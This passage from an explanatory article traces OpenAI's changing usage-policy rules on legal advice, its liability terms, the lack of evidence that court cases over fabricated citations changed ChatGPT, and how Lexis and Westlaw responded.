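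### OpenAI's policy on legal advice

Meanwhile OpenAI has changed its rules for users several times.

| Version | Rule on legal advice | Explanation in OpenAI's changelog |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | No unauthorised practice of law, meaning advice that no qualified person has reviewed | More specific guidance for high-risk industries |
| 29 October 2025 | No "tailored advice that requires a license" without a licensed professional's involvement | One set of policies for all products |
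| 20 November 2026 | No building or offering AI tools that give others such advice without a licensed professional's involvement | Clarifications about training other models, children and high-stakes uses |

OpenAI's changelog dates the restriction, part of its guidance for high-risk industries, to 15 February 2023, two weeks before LoDuca filed the *Mata* brief. Nippon claims in its complaint that the terms did not prohibit legal uses before October 2025, but a 2023 briefing by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard contradicts this. The briefing quotes OpenAI's reason for the restriction, that its models "are not fine-tuned to provide legal advice".

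OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025) did not stop ChatGPT from giving legal advice, though some lawyers celebrated them as a ban, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* (2025). ChatGPT still drafted contracts on request, and OpenAI said ChatGPT's behaviour had not changed. Oliver Roberts, a lawyer who specialises in AI, called the new wording "just a shift in liability". He expected it to hurt self-represented people most, because they would keep asking for legal advice and OpenAI could accuse them of breaking its terms.

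The wording in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) reduces that risk because it is aimed at people who build or offer tools for others, so a tenant who asks about their own eviction no longer seems to break the rule. The policy separately forbids automating "high-stakes actions" in legal matters, including submissions, without human review, so having an AI agent file a brief that nobody had read would break it.

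Users still carry nearly all of the risk. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) tell them to evaluate the output before using it and not to treat it as a substitute for professional advice, and state that they rely on it at their "sole risk". The terms limit OpenAI's liability to $100 or what the user paid in the previous twelve months, whichever is greater. A business that uses the service must also cover OpenAI's losses from other people's claims over that use, as far as the law allows. A small law firm that cited a fake case could therefore have to pay OpenAI's losses if the opposing party sued OpenAI. The opposing party has not agreed to these terms, so they do not directly limit what it can claim.

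### Product changes and the court cases

It has not been proven that the court cases led to better chatbots. No entry in OpenAI's policy changelog mentions a court case or an invented citation, and no public OpenAI document seems to attribute a change in ChatGPT itself to the filings. The company has worked on hallucination for years, but every kind of user wants correct answers, so the court cases need not have prompted that work. Its 2025 post on the subject used dissertation titles and birthdays as examples.

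The Princeton results also make it seem unlikely that OpenAI made a sustained effort to fix legal citations. GPT-5.1 fabricated more of them than GPT-4o had, after a year in which the number of court cases rose sharply. A company tracking this error closely would probably have noticed the increase. OpenAI may have missed it, or may have known about it and judged other improvements more important. Either explanation suggests that the court cases had limited influence on the product.

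Better evidence of a link would be a release note listing the filings as a reason for a new citation check, or a safety report with each model's rate of invented cases. Internal records could also emerge in a lawsuit such as Nippon's if the court denies the request to dismiss it.

Legal publishers changed their products in response to the filings. Lexis introduced its warning label in late June 2023, within days of the *Mata* ruling, and was replacing it with a more prominent one in June 2026. It also plans to let readers jump to the first suspected fake in a decision and see what kind of error it is. UNC Law Library reports that both Lexis and Westlaw had occasionally linked a fake citation to the real case at the same volume and page. Lexis designed the new system to prevent this. Westlaw has added a heading for lawyers' use of AI to its century-old index of legal topics. These changes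 help people reading court decisions but don't help anyone asking a chatbot to find one.
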